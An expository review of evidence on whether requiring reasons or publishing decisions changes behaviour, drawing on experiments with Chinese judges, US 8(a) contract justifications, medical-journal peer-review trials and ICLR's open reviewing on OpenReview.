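Liu's publicity experiment tested whether expecting readers is enough to change a decision. The participants were judges at the college in Hangzhou, but a different group from those in the experiments on writing reasons first. They read about a bank clerk, Zhang Quan, who jumped into a swollen river to save a boy, pushed him to the shore and drowned. Zhang's father claimed on his son's life insurance, but the company refused to pay because the policy excluded deaths from risks the insured person had deliberately taken. Liu expected sympathy to favour the father and careful reading of the contract to favour the company.

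Some judges, chosen at random, learned before deciding that students in a legal writing class at Peking University would discuss their decisions and reasoning anonymously. Of these 25 judges, 16 awarded the father full compensation, four reduced it and five gave him nothing. Among the 29 judges not told about the students, the numbers were 18, three and eight. Chance alone would produce differences at least this large about 72% of the time. The average award was 740,909 yuan with the announcement and 678,571 without it, a small gap given how much the awards varied. If anything, the judges who expected readers were slightly more generous to the father, the opposite of what Liu had predicted.

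However, the experiment included only 54 verdicts. The true effect on the share of judges awarding full compensation could plausibly be anywhere from a fall of 24 percentage points to a rise of 28, so a modest effect in either direction would probably not have been detected.

The announcement was also a weak form of publication, as Liu acknowledges. Judges would remain anonymous, so only their collective pride as judges from Zhejiang was at stake. The students couldn't overturn a decision or affect anyone's career. (A summary table in the dissertation describes a stronger announcement, involving the national media and a famous website, but the text given to judges mentions only the students.) The experiment is therefore a poor test of the idea that judges take care to protect their reputations, because it didn't put any judge's personal reputation at risk.

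Readers with some power over the decision may matter more. In an earlier experiment by Stiglitz, people divided money with a partner, and those who had to explain their choice gave more. The effect seemed particularly strong when they expected someone to review their explanation. A post on Notice & Comment, the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, describes similar results from Stiglitz's experiments on official decisions. People who had to give reasons kept closer to what the law required, especially if they knew others would review those reasons.

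### Explaining contracts above $20 million

The US government spends around half a trillion dollars a year on contracts. Under a 1984 law, agencies must normally let firms compete for them, and an official who wants to buy from one chosen firm must justify this in writing. The Congressional Research Service (2026) reports that agencies still have to justify most purchases made without competition. Accepted grounds include urgent need, national security and the lack of any other firm that can do the job.

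Until 2011, officials did not have to explain why they skipped competition for a contract under the 8(a) programme, which is for small firms owned by socially and economically disadvantaged people and is named after a section of the Small Business Act. They generally had to hold a competition among 8(a) firms for contracts above $4 million if they expected at least two firms to bid at a fair price.

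Congress changed this after concerns about the programme's growth and possible corruption. From 16 March 2011, officials had to write a justification before awarding an 8(a) contract worth more than $20 million without competition. The document had to describe what the agency needed, identify the legal exemption, and explain why the award was in the agency's interest and the price was fair. Another official had to approve it, and the agency had to publish it. The rules on when officials could skip competition stayed the same, so Stiglitz can attribute a change in behaviour to the new duty to explain.

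#### Comparing large contracts with small ones

Stiglitz used difference-in-differences, comparing the change in large contracts after 2011 with the change in 8(a) contracts between $4 million and $20 million, which the rule did not affect. Comparing only large contracts before and after 2011 would not be enough, because officials might have been moving towards competition anyway.

Suppose, for example, that officials held competitions for 60% of large contracts and 50% of small ones before the rule changed, and for 85% and 45% afterwards. The share rose by 25 percentage points for large contracts and fell by 5 for small ones, so the estimated effect is 25 − (−5) = 30 points. This assumes that both shares would have changed by the same amount if the rule had stayed the same.

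Stiglitz applied this to 2,461 new contracts awarded between January 2007 and September 2015. In a 2021 draft of the study, the simplest estimate was that the duty to explain raised the share of large contracts open to competition by 25 percentage points. The estimate was 35 points after adjusting for differences between years and agencies, and 31 points after also adjusting for the firms and the location of the work. The margins of error are wide, running from roughly 15 to 55 points for the 35-point estimate. Stiglitz found no statistically detectable sign that large contracts had already begun to diverge from small ones in the year before the rule.

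These effects are large compared with what the legal duty to compete seems to have achieved by itself. Among contracts for services and other non-manufactured goods with individually owned firms, officials held competitions for about 32% of those worth just under $4 million, where the law did not require them, and about 50% of those just above. The comparison is rough because the contracts differ, but it suggests that making officials explain themselves changed their decisions at least as much as the rule did.

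#### What happens at the threshold

Stiglitz also compared contracts on either side of $20 million after the rule took effect. A $19 million contract should be much like a $21 million one, except that only the larger needs a justification, so the duty to explain is a likely cause of any jump in competition at $20 million. Stiglitz fitted a line to the contracts on each side, giving more weight to those near the threshold, and measured the gap between the lines at the threshold. The share of contracts open to competition jumped by about 50 percentage points. Before 2011 there was no clear jump.

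This method goes wrong if officials can choose which side of the threshold a contract falls on. An official who favours a firm but cannot justify choosing it might trim a $20.5 million contract to $19.9 million. Hard-to-justify awards would then collect just below the threshold, and the jump would look larger than the real effect on decisions. In the draft, Stiglitz found an unusual number of contracts just under $20 million, but did not blame the new rule because the pile-up was if anything larger before the reform. In the version published in the Journal of Legal Studies in 2025, Stiglitz reports that sophisticated parties did sort contracts around the threshold. The 50-point figure is therefore unreliable, and the comparison of large and small contracts is the better guide.

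Sorting might distort that comparison too. Stiglitz dropped every contract within $1 million of the threshold, and the estimates hardly changed. But an official could still avoid the rule by cutting a contract by more than $1 million, or by awarding $15 million now and adding $10 million later. Stiglitz found that the rule had a weaker effect on additions that took a contract past $20 million, which suggests that officials complied less often in those cases.

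Some of the rise Stiglitz found may also have come from contracts without competition disappearing or shrinking below $20 million, since large awards became rarer after the rule. If 60 of 100 large contracts go through a competition and 30 of the other 40 disappear or shrink below $20 million, the share with competition rises from 60% to 86% without any extra competitions.

Audit figures for the Pentagon suggest that the duty to give reasons wasn't the only cause of the change in how officials awarded contracts. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, found that the number of large 8(a) contracts awarded without competition fell from 2011 (Clemens, 2016, *GAO Reports Decline in DoD's $20M+ Sole-Source Contracts to Small Biz*). The trade publication Inside Defense reports that the number awarded through competition rose, so officials seem to have switched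 at least some purchases. But the contracting officials whom the auditors interviewed overwhelmingly credited a department-wide push for competition. If that push affected small contracts equally, Stiglitz's method would remove its effect from the estimate. If managers concentrated on the largest contracts, the push accounts for some of the estimated effect.

#### Did the reasons do the work?

The new rule required officials to write a justification, get a superior's approval and have the justification published, and each requirement could have changed their behaviour. Stiglitz's data can't separate the three requirements, so the study doesn't show that publication had any effect by itself. Approval may have mattered most, since a superior can refuse a weak justification immediately.

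The official could also avoid writing a justification by holding a competition. Stiglitz calls this kind of duty "comply-or-explain". Some officials may have tried to write a justification and found that they didn't have a good one, much as judges can find that they are unable to write an opinion supporting their initial view. Others may have had a good reason but chosen competition to avoid the paperwork. Both cases would appear in the data as successes for reason-giving, though in the second any tedious form might have had the same effect.

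Most judges have to write reasons whichever way they decide. Stiglitz argues that the comparison still holds fairly well, because a judge who follows a clear precedent needs little more than a citation, while one who departs from it has to explain why. This seems right for cases with an obvious default, but it is less helpful in a dispute about which of two witnesses to believe, where a careful judgment for either side takes about as much explaining.

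It is also unclear whether the officials' decisions became more accurate. For firms owned by individuals, the law generally required competition, so more of it probably meant better compliance. For firms owned by Native American tribes and Alaska Native corporations, however, officials could lawfully award 8(a) contracts of any size without competition. More than a third of the contracts in the study went to these firms. An official who opened one of those purchases to competition to avoid explaining the lack of it served Congress's wish for more competition, but did not correct a breach of the law.

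#### Who lost out

Stiglitz estimates that after the reform the number of large contracts fell by a little over half, relative to the trend in small ones. Some of the missing awards may have been favours that nobody could defend in public, which the reform was meant to prevent. Others may have been useful purchases that officials gave up on. The data don't show how many were of each kind, and some of the drop may reflect officials trimming contracts to fit under $20 million.

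Different firms also won contracts. Relative to small contracts, the share of large awards going to tribal firms fell by about 35 percentage points, while the share going to firms with addresses in or near Washington rose by about 21. The share of work done around Washington didn't change reliably, so the shift was in who held the contracts. Stiglitz thinks firms near the capital may have better access to lawyers who know the new procedures. Alternatively, tribal firms may have held more of the contracts that officials could not justify. Or they may have lost awards because they had relied most on awards without competition, which the law still allowed but which now took more effort.

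A similar problem could arise in other institutions that demand reasons. The quality of a written case depends partly on the decision it defends and partly on writing skill, or being able to pay for a skilled writer. Reviewers who judge decisions by their explanations will tend to reward good writing as well as good decisions.

### Taking the duty away

Cases where a government relaxes a duty to give reasons can be as informative as cases where it imposes one. In 2002 the US Department of Justice issued rules that let the Board of Immigration Appeals, which hears appeals from immigration judges, uphold decisions without giving substantial reasons of its own. A migrant who lost might then be able to read why the judge ruled against them but not why the board agreed.

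Stiglitz mentions this rule as an example of a change that is harder to study than the one in procurement. With contracts, a dollar threshold separates the cases that need reasons from those that don't, and researchers can easily see whether a competition took place. The immigration rule let the board choose when to issue short affirmances, so its members might save them for the easiest appeals, just as appeal judges leave routine opinions unpublished. A researcher would also need some way to tell which migrants should have won. If the board upheld more decisions after 2002, it could have become careless, or it could have been clearing a backlog of weak appeals more quickly.

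The 8(a) programme may offer a better test, because its thresholds now differ between agencies. Most agencies must justify awards without competition above $25 million, but the Department of Defense only has to do so above $100 million, according to the Claremont Institute, a conservative think tank. The department is by far the programme's largest user, with $8.2 billion in 8(a) awards in the 2025 financial year. If the duty to explain was what changed officials' decisions in 2011, awards without competition between $25 million and $100 million should have become more common at the department since its threshold rose, but not at other agencies.

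## Do journal reviewers write better reviews when others will see them?

Stiglitz could not tell which part of the contract rule changed officials' behaviour, because all its requirements took effect on the same day. Medical journals can test one change at a time, because an editor can randomly choose what to tell each reviewer. Several journals ran such trials from the 1990s onwards. They found small gains in the quality of reviews or none, while somewhat more reviewers refused and reviews took somewhat longer.

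Discussions of "open peer review" often combine two changes, naming the reviewer and publishing the review. In a signed review, the journal names the reviewer to the paper's authors or to the public. A journal can send signed reviews to authors without publishing them, or publish reviews without naming the reviewers. These changes could easily have different effects. Reviewers whose names go to the authors may one day need a job or a grant from them. Publishing reviews anonymously avoids that worry, but still lets strangers see whether the criticisms hold up.

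### Naming the reviewer to the authors

*Effect of open peer review on quality of reviews and on reviewers' recommendations* (van Rooyen, Godlee and colleagues, 1999) reports a trial that the BMJ, a general medical journal based in London, ran on 125 consecutive manuscripts in early 1998. An editor picked two reviewers for each manuscript, and a computer chose at random which one the journal would ask to be named to the authors, while the other stayed anonymous. Because both reviewers read the same manuscript, an unusually good or bad one could not bias the comparison.

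Two editors then scored each review without knowing which reviewer had agreed to be named. The paper's corresponding author also scored both reviews, with the names removed, before learning whether the BMJ would publish the paper.

They all used the review quality instrument, a form with seven items, each scored from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent). Four items cover how well the reviewer discussed the importance of the research question, the paper's originality, its method and its presentation. The other three cover whether the comments were constructive, whether the reviewer supported them, and how well the review dealt with the authors' interpretation of their results. A review's score is the average of the seven. Before the trial, the researchers decided that a difference of less than 0.4 points would not matter to an editor.

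Across the 113 manuscripts with complete ratings, editors gave named reviewers an average quality score of 3.09 and anonymous reviewers 3.06. The true difference could plausibly be between 0.12 points in favour of anonymity and 0.19 in favour of naming, so the trial rules out an effect large enough to matter to editors in either direction. Authors scored named reviewers slightly higher, at 2.99 against 2.83, but the difference was statistically significant on only one item, how well reviewers backed up their comments. Named and anonymous reviewers spent about the same time on their reports.

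Asking reviewers to be named did put some of them off. Of the 125 reviewers whom the journal first asked to be named, 44 (35%) declined to review, compared with 29 (23%) of those who would stay anonymous. The gap of 12 percentage points was barely statistically significant, and the true difference could be anywhere from close to zero to 24 points. Nine of the 44 said they declined mainly because they opposed open review in principle.

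The refusals also make the quality scores harder to interpret. When a reviewer declined, the journal asked someone else, so all the signed reviews came from people willing to sign. The trial makes naming reviewers look better than it is if those who declined would have written careless reports, and worse if they were the most candid critics.

### What a quality score leaves out

The instrument rates the text of a review. Van Rooyen and colleagues point out that it can't measure the review's accuracy, so a highly rated report may contain mistaken comments. Suppose the reviewer of the tutoring study cites the children's starting scores and suggests a fix. That review should score well on method, constructiveness and substantiation, and it would score just as well if the reviewer had misread the table, unless the editor checked the table.

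The scores also depend on who gives them. Authors gave reviews that recommended publication an average of 3.20 and reviews that recommended rejection 2.65, while the editors scored the two kinds almost the same. The two editors agreed only moderately with each other (correlation 0.66). In *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues report a separate trial at a machine-learning conference on the biases of people who rate reviews.

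Another trial at the BMJ came closer to measuring accuracy. The researchers put errors into a paper, sent it to 420 reviewers, and asked some of them to sign their reports. Among the 221 who replied, the two groups that signed noticed an average of 1.7 and 1.8 weaknesses, and the two that did not sign noticed 2.1 and 1.9. These differences are small enough to be due to chance, so signing did not make reviewers noticeably better at finding mistakes. The trial used only one paper, though, and reviewers may work harder on a real submission than on a test.

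Neither kind of trial shows whether the journal published the right papers. To test that, researchers would need to know which manuscripts deserved publication, and van Rooyen and colleagues note that there is no agreed way to measure a manuscript's quality.

### Slightly better, politer and more lenient

Some trials did find that signed reviews were better. Van Rooyen, Godlee and Evans reported a larger BMJ trial, with 527 manuscripts, in the medical journal JAMA in 1998. Some reviewers learned that the BMJ would name them to the paper's other reviewer but not to its authors. Their reviews were slightly better, but the difference, though statistically significant, was too small to matter to editors. The researchers also included reviewers who did not know they were in a study, and found no sign that knowing changed how people reviewed.

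The British Journal of Psychiatry ran a trial with 245 reviewers who had agreed in advance to be named to authors. Signed reviews scored 3.35 on the quality instrument and unsigned ones 3.14. The difference was again significant but smaller than 0.4 points. Signed reviews were also more courteous, averaging 4.51 on a scale from 1 (abusive) to 5 (excellent), though unsigned ones were mostly polite too, averaging 4.27. Reviewers who signed reported spending about 24 minutes longer on each review, but only about half of all reviewers gave a time.

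Reviewers who signed also recommended rejection less often, 18% of the time compared with 33% for those who did not sign. This could mean that reviewers who must sign hold back criticism, or that anonymous reviewers are too harsh. We can't tell which from the trial without an independent measure of which papers deserved rejection. An editor who knows about the difference can allow for it, but only by relying less on reviewers' recommendations.

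The journal also had its editors score 57 reviews by people who had refused to be named. These averaged 2.78, well below both randomised groups, so a journal that insists on signatures may lose some of its weaker reviewers. But these people weren't randomly assigned, and they may have differed from the others in many ways.

Self-selection is a bigger problem in studies that let reviewers choose whether to sign. *The effects of blinding on the quality of peer review* (1990), an early trial at the Journal of General Internal Medicine, asked but did not require reviewers to sign, and those who signed wrote more constructive reviews. Van Rooyen and colleagues observe that people who think they have done a good job may simply be more willing to sign. *The academic impact of Open Science*, a 2025 literature review, cites a comparison from the publisher MDPI in which signed reviews were 15% longer,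 but signing there is optional, so the same doubt applies.

*Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* (Bruce, Chauvin and colleagues, 2016) is a meta-analysis of the randomised trials in biomedical journals. It estimates that naming reviewers improves the quality of their reports by 0.14 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from 0.05 to 0.24. The standard deviation of scores in the BMJ trials is about 0.7 points, so this is a gain of about 0.1 points on the five-point scale, or a quarter of the smallest difference that the BMJ's researchers thought worth having. The trials had very similar results, so the small gain is probably real.

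Bruce and colleagues also found that naming reviewers cut their odds of recommending rejection by 44%. If anonymous reviewers would recommend rejecting 50 papers out of 100, named ones would recommend rejecting about 36. The estimate is rough because results varied between trials, and the true number could be anywhere from 25 to 48.

### Telling reviewers that the public may read their reports

The pooled figure of 0.14 covers only trials that revealed reviewers' names to the authors or to another reviewer. Bruce and colleagues left out the one trial that tested publishing reviews on the web, because reviewers in both of its groups signed their reports.

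That trial, reported in *Effect on peer review of telling reviewers* (van Rooyen, Delamothe and Evans, 2010), used manuscripts that the BMJ sent out for review between November 1999 and July 2000. The journal already normally sent authors signed reports. The researchers randomly assigned 558 papers to two groups and looked for one reviewer for each paper. Once a reviewer had agreed to take part, the journal told them whether their signed report would go only to the authors or might also appear on the BMJ's website with the published paper. The researchers had 471 reviews after excluding papers for reasons that included not finding a reviewer and not getting the authors' consent.

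Editors gave reviewers who expected possible publication an average score of 3.40, and the rest 3.36. The true difference probably lies between 0.09 points in favour of the old procedure and 0.17 in favour of publication, so again any effect is too small to matter. Reviewers who knew that the public might read their reports said they spent an average of 182 minutes on them, against 157 for the others, though the true difference could plausibly be as small as 3 minutes or as large as 47. The extra 25 minutes are about 16% more work for people who are mostly unpaid, with no visible improvement in their reviews.

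The one hint of a benefit is that, among papers the BMJ eventually accepted, editors rated the reviews in the publication group 0.29 points higher. But reviewers couldn't have known which papers the journal would accept, the authors' ratings showed no gap, and the researchers made enough comparisons that one or two would probably look significant by chance.

The BMJ approached 1,039 reviewers and 568 (55%) declined to take part, which the researchers describe as a drawback of posting reviews online. However, reviewers declined before they knew which group their paper was in, and the acceptance rates in the two groups were almost identical (46% and 45%), so the trial can't show how many declined because their reviews might be published. Among the first reviewers approached for papers that stayed in the study, 45% of those who declined said they were too busy and another 28% never replied.

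These refusals could also help explain why quality did not change. Only reviewers willing to have their reports made public entered the trial, and van Rooyen and colleagues suggest that they may already have been more careful than others. If so, telling them that a report would go online might have changed their reviews less than it would change an ordinary reviewer's.

The prospect of readers seems to have had as little effect on Liu's judges. But the BMJ's reviewers signed their reports, and had enough in common to know that colleagues might read them. The BMJ trial is also nine times the size of Liu's. It is much better evidence that an audience with no power over the decision does little to improve reviews by people who already expect the authors to read them.

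### Journals that began publishing reports

The BMJ's reviewers were already used to signing, so they may not be typical. *The effect of publishing peer review reports on referee behavior* (Bravo, Grimaldo and colleagues, 2019) studied five Elsevier journals in different fields that began publishing the reports on accepted papers. Reviewers could not opt out of publication but could choose whether the journal named them. The data covered 9,220 submissions and 18,525 reviews from 2010 to 2017.

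Publishing review reports had no detectable effect on reviewers' willingness to review or on their recommendations after the researchers adjusted for the trend over time. The share of invited reviewers who agreed to review fell from 43.6% before the change to 30.9% afterwards, but the decline seems to have started before the change, and five similar Elsevier journals that did not publish reports had the same kind of decline. Reviewers took about 30 days after the change, compared with 28 before, and that difference also disappeared after adjustment.

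Bravo and colleagues used software to score how positive and how subjective the reports were, and found only slight changes. They did not measure the quality of the reports. The software relies on a list of words common in product reviews, so it's a crude guide to scientific criticism. Only 8.1% of reviewers let the journal publish their names. Those who did gave noticeably more favourable recommendations, probably because it is easier to sign a friendly review.

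Published reports tend to be more detailed than unpublished ones. Álvarez-García, García-Costa and colleagues (2026), in *Published peer review reports have higher informative content than unpublished reports*, compared reports from 233 medical journals. Their conference abstract on the study, *Comparison of Content in Published and Unpublished Peer Review Reports*, gives a median length of 22 sentences for published reports and 17 for unpublished ones. The biggest difference was in sentences that suggested improvements or solutions. However, the published reports came from Springer Nature and the unpublished ones from Elsevier, so much of the gap could reflect how the two companies choose and instruct their reviewers.

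In *Retrospective analysis of the quality of reports by author-suggested and non-author-suggested reviewers*, Kowalczuk, Dudbridge and colleagues (2015) compared two more closely matched journals, both published by BioMed Central and similar in size and rejection rate. BMC Infectious Diseases used open review and BMC Microbiology kept its reviewers anonymous. BioMed Central staff later described the result as "a slight tendency towards higher quality" under open review. This is in line with the trials, although infectious disease researchers may also write different reviews from microbiologists.

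The British Journal of Surgery posted 110 manuscripts online for public review and emailed more than 7,000 people, but only 59 of them wrote reviews, and 66 of the papers got none. The Scholarly Kitchen, a blog about academic publishing, reports that these reviews averaged 2.35 for quality, compared with 3.52 for reviews the journal commissioned in the usual way. Since nobody assigned reviewers at random, the lower scores may be due more to who answers a mass email than to openness.

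### The argument from fairness

The BMJ's researchers thought open review could be worth adopting even if it did not improve reviews. In 1999, van Rooyen and colleagues wrote that it seemed unjust for authors to be "judged" by people hiding behind anonymity, and that the ethical arguments outweighed the practical concerns. The researchers reached the same conclusion in 2010 despite the extra time and the refusals. Their paper quotes Drummond Rennie, a supporter of open review, who compared editors and reviewers to judges and warned that "justice is ill served by secrecy". They added that open review lets reviewers receive credit and shows prospective authors what the journal means by peer review.

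On this view, the trials had only to show that openness does no serious harm, and for the text of reviews they mostly do. To detect damage to working relationships, the BMJ sent out a "yellow card" with papers, on which authors and reviewers could report trouble in confidence. It received one report in nearly five years. But the researchers admit that general medicine has a very wide pool of reviewers, so feuds are less likely than in a small specialty where everyone knows everyone. Named reviewers may be too lenient, which the quality instrument can't measure. It also matters a little that BMJ staff helped to run both trials and that the journal was committed to opening up its reviewing.

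Fairness is a stronger reason to tell authors who reviewed their papers than to publish the reviews. Authors whose papers are rejected have the strongest interest in knowing who judged their work and why, and a signed report gives them both. The BMJ posted no documents for rejected papers, so publication gave those authors nothing extra.

Fairness is another argument for anonymity. A junior researcher who exposes a powerful professor's error may suffer for it later, and the 91.9% of reviewers who declined to be named in the Elsevier journals may have had similar worries. Bravo and colleagues conclude that open review works "at least when referees are able to protect their anonymity".

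### Nature's policy since June 2025

Nature publishes the reviewers' reports and the authors' replies for accepted research papers submitted from 16 June 2025, and reviewers remain anonymous unless they choose otherwise. This is partially open reviewing, in which a journal releases anonymous reviews by default only for the papers it accepts. According to the publisher's press release, *Transparent peer review (TPR) now standard* (2025), authors could opt in from 2020. A sister journal, Nature Communications, began offering to publish reviews in 2016 and made this standard for direct submissions in 2022.

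Nobody seems to have studied yet whether Nature's reviews have changed. This would be hard to do well because the rule took effect for all new submissions at once, leaving no comparison group inside the journal. Researchers could compare reports from before and after the change, but they would need the older reports that authors chose not to publish. *The present and future of peer review*, a 2025 review, says that such comparisons are more robust than comparisons between journals but can still mislead, because much else in publishing changes over time.

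A new trial would best answer this question, but few journals have run one. In 2016, Bruce and colleagues found only seven randomised trials since 2004 of any measure to improve biomedical peer review. Ross-Hellauer and Horbach were still calling for more experiments in 2024, in *Lack of experimentation has stalled the debate on open peer review*. Some of the newer trials come from computer science conferences, including one by Rastogi, Song and colleagues on whether reviewers should know one another's names when they discuss a paper (*Anonymizing Reviewers to Each Other in Peer Review Discussions*).

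Publishing reviews has clearly let outsiders study reviewing. *Demanding peer review is associated with higher impact in published science* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to sort the published correspondence on Nature Communications papers from 2017 to 2024. It found that reviewers press hardest in the first round and focus on a paper's core claims rather than its presentation. Accepted papers that had faced stronger criticism and heavier revision later received more citations. *On The Peer Review Reports* (Maddi and Miotti, 2024) similarly found that papers with reports longer than about 950 words received more citations.

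A link between heavier criticism and more citations doesn't show that demanding reviewers improve papers. Ambitious papers may attract more of both, and editors probably accept a heavily criticised paper only if it has unusual strengths. Citations don't show that a paper is correct either. To find out whether reviewers' criticisms lead to good decisions, researchers also need the reviews of rejected papers, which Nature does not publish but some machine-learning conferences do.

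## What does OpenReview show about publishing every review?

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) publishes the reviews of every paper it considers, so its archive, unlike Nature's, includes the reviews of rejected papers. ICLR is one of the biggest conferences in machine learning, a field where conferences review full-length papers and rank alongside the best journals.

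ICLR uses OpenReview, a peer review website launched in 2013. Authors upload a paper without their names, and usually three or four anonymous reviewers each post a score and a written report. The authors reply, the reviewers can change their minds, and an area chair (a more senior researcher) reads the exchange and recommends a decision. OpenReview keeps a record of each step. In *OpenReview Should be Protected and Leveraged as a Community Asset for Research*, Sun, Shen and van der Schaar (2025) count over 36,000 submissions to ICLR between 2017 and 2025, with the yearly number rising from fewer than 500 to more than 11,600. For the 2026 conference, ICLR reports 76,139 reviews by 18,054 reviewers.

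### Three release policies

A conference can use OpenReview and still keep its reviews private. *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review* (Rao, Payan and colleagues, 2025) compares the policies of ICLR and two conferences of similar standing, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) and the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Reviewers stay anonymous at all three.

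| | ICLR (fully open) | NeurIPS (partially open) | ICML until 2025 (closed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | All, from submission onwards | Accepted papers, plus rejected ones if the authors agree | Accepted papers only |
| Reviews | All, soon after reviewers submit them | Same papers, after the decisions | None |
| Public comments | Before and after the decisions, with or without a name | After the decisions, with a name | None |

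Other conferences have been slow to follow ICLR. Yang (2025), in *Paper Copilot*, gathered ten years of data on 24 conferences and similar venues and found that many had moved to OpenReview, but the amount they disclosed had hardly changed.

### Are the reviews at ICLR more accurate?

Rao and colleagues tried to measure whether the statements in a review are correct, which the medical journals' quality scores left out. They randomly picked one review of each paper accepted at ICLR 2023 and NeurIPS 2022, 4,244 reviews in all, and had OpenAI's language model GPT-5 grade them. They chose these two conferences because their reviewing periods were close together and ended before ChatGPT appeared, so the reviewers were unlikely to have used AI to write their reports.

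GPT-5 graded each review in three ways. For correctness, it checked each factual statement about the paper against the paper itself. For completeness, it listed the paper's claimed contributions and checked whether the review mentioned each one, ignoring the opening summary because reviewers often reword the abstract there. For substantiation, it checked whether the reviewer had backed up each criticism.

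| Average per review | ICLR 2023 | NeurIPS 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Factual statements that are correct | 87.6% | 81.1% |
| Paper's claims that the review mentions | 48.5% | 46.2% |
| Criticisms that the reviewer backs up | 87.1% | 88.2% |

The first two differences are statistically significant and the third is not. The average ICLR review made 9.379 factual statements, of which 12.40% were wrong, or about 9.379 × 0.1240 = 1.16 wrong statements. The average NeurIPS review contained about 9.115 × 0.1893 = 1.73. A hundred ICLR reviews would contain about 56 fewer wrong statements than a hundred NeurIPS reviews. These figures are approximate because they come from multiplying averages.

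That would be a useful improvement, but GPT-5 still counted at least one mistake in 61% of the ICLR reviews and 78% of the NeurIPS reviews. The gap in completeness is tiny. The NeurIPS papers made slightly more claims, so reviewers at both conferences mentioned about four claims per paper.

### Other explanations for the gap

Nobody assigned papers or reviewers to the two conferences at random, and the conferences differ in more than their release policies. ICLR's discussion period lasted about six weeks, compared with two at NeurIPS, which gave authors more time to point out reviewers' mistakes and reviewers more time to correct their reports. The extra discussion might therefore have made ICLR's reviews more accurate even if they had never been published.

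The discussion also affects how GPT-5 grades a review. Suppose a reviewer complains that a paper has no comparison with a rival method, and the authors add one and upload a new version. Rao and colleagues could get only the new version, so the reviewer would appear to GPT-5 to have been wrong. To prevent this, they also gave GPT-5 the authors' replies, which might say "we have added this comparison". But ICLR authors wrote an average of 2.26 replies to each review and NeurIPS authors 2.04, so GPT-5 had more chances to avoid this mistake when grading ICLR reviews.

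This could account for some of the gap of 0.56 mistakes per review, though probably not all of it. To produce the whole gap, GPT-5 would have to misjudge more than one extra valid criticism for every two NeurIPS reviews, compared with ICLR, which is a lot to expect from 11% more replies. Rao and colleagues acknowledge the problem and call their results preliminary.

The sample also leaves out reviews of rejected papers, where the two policies differ most. Rao and colleagues couldn't compare these fairly, because NeurIPS releases them only when the authors agree. A NeurIPS reviewer who expects a paper to be rejected may assume that outsiders will never read the report, while an ICLR reviewer knows that they can read it. NeurIPS eventually publishes the reviews of accepted papers too, so every review in the study became public. The study also had no reviews from a closed conference, because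 closed conferences don't release them.

GPT-5's grades are uncertain. Two people scored ten reviews for correctness, starting from the statements GPT-5 had picked out. Their scores correlated with GPT-5's at 0.38 and 0.41, and with each other's at 0.43, but ten reviews are too few to show much. GPT-5's substantiation scores correlated at only 0.17 with labels that other researchers had given 110 reviews by hand, partly because GPT-5 counted many more remarks as criticisms. Random grading errors would tend to hide a difference between the conferences. An error that affects one conference more than the other, as the missing replies might, would be a more serious problem.

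Yang compares reviewers' ratings of their own confidence and suggests that public scrutiny makes ICLR reviewers more cautious. In 2024 their confidence averaged 3.53, compared with 3.58 at NeurIPS. But the difference is about a tenth of the usual spread between papers, and the two averages were identical in 2022.

The comparison by Rao and colleagues is therefore weak evidence that full openness makes reviews slightly more accurate. A conference could get much better evidence by choosing at random which papers' reviews to publish and telling the reviewers in advance, as the BMJ did.

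### What reviewers and authors say

Rao and colleagues also surveyed 2,385 ICLR 2025 participants in August and September 2025. Most (79%) had recently been both an author and a reviewer at a major machine-learning conference. Of those surveyed, 48% agreed that they felt more incentive to write a high-quality review when a conference might publish it, and about 15% disagreed.

However, feeling an incentive may not change what people write. About 80% said they were no more or less critical at open conferences than at closed ones, while 12% said they were more critical and 6% less. But among those most afraid of being identified, 26% said they softened their criticism and 17% said they sharpened it. Some reviewers who changed their approach wanted to avoid public fights with authors or commenters. Others held back because a harsh review might harm the paper when it was submitted elsewhere.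 In the free-text answers, 47 people wrote that openness was not the main influence on review quality.

Respondents supported openness much more for accepted papers than for rejected ones. Most (56%) wanted conferences to publish the reviews of accepted papers and let authors choose for rejected ones, as NeurIPS does, while 33% wanted all reviews published. Only 27% wanted conferences to release every submitted paper, including rejected ones. The sample probably overstates support for openness, since all respondents had chosen to take part in a fully open conference and only about one in nine of ICLR's reviewers replied.

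Support also seems to have fallen since ICLR's first year on OpenReview. In a 2013 survey by Soergel and colleagues, about 60% said public comments had helped them improve a paper, compared with about 30% in 2025. ICLR was a small conference in 2013, so participants may have been keener on the experiment than the thousands who attend now.

#### Learning from other people's reviews

About 75% of respondents said they sometimes found public reviews useful for understanding papers they had neither written nor reviewed. About 58% said public reviews had helped them learn to write their own, with the share at about 70% among PhD students but only 40% among professors. Wald hoped judges would learn from the record in the same way. Such learning may be the best-supported benefit of publication, though the evidence for it is self-reported.

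Inexperienced reviewers may also imitate poor published reviews until these become normal, a risk that Sun and colleagues illustrate with a model borrowed from population genetics. If one year has G good reviews and B bad ones, the chance that a review in the next year is bad is B / ((1 + s)G + B), where s measures how strongly reviewers prefer to copy good reviews. Suppose 20 reviews out of 100 are bad. If reviewers copy at random (s = 0), about 20% will be bad next year too. If s is 0.5, the share drops to 20/140, or about 14%. If s is −0.25, meaning that bad reviews are easier to copy, it rises to 25%. The model suggests that a conference should act before bad reviewing becomes established. But nobody has measured s, and reviews aren't simply good or bad, as Sun and colleagues admit.

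#### Fear of a visible rejection

The biggest worry in Rao and colleagues' survey was resubmission bias, in which reviewers judge a paper more harshly because they know another conference rejected it. About 42% of respondents ranked it first among five possible effects of publishing rejected papers and their reviews. Stelmakh and colleagues found this bias in a 2021 study of novice reviewers.

About 28% of authors said they sometimes avoided submitting to fully open conferences, and more than half of those who explained why mentioned resubmission bias. Some reported that they or a close collaborator had substantially revised a rejected paper, sent it to another conference and received word-for-word copies of the old reviews. Reviewers who copy old reviews are using published reasons instead of reading the paper.

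An earlier rejection may reflect a real flaw, but it is an unreliable signal. In a 2014 experiment at NeurIPS, two committees that independently judged the same papers disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A reviewer who sees an earlier rejection may therefore repeat a decision that was bad luck. The harm is probably greatest for papers that have improved since, because the old criticisms stay online. A few respondents worried most about junior researchers, who have less of a reputation to offset an unfair review.

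Some authors also avoid open conferences because their paper isn't finished. Conferences might welcome this because it spares reviewers some weak papers, though other authors submit rough work to get feedback or give students experience. Publishing reviews therefore affects which papers authors submit as well as how reviewers treat them, much as some federal contracts disappeared when officials had to justify them. That makes it even harder to compare reviews at open and closed conferences.

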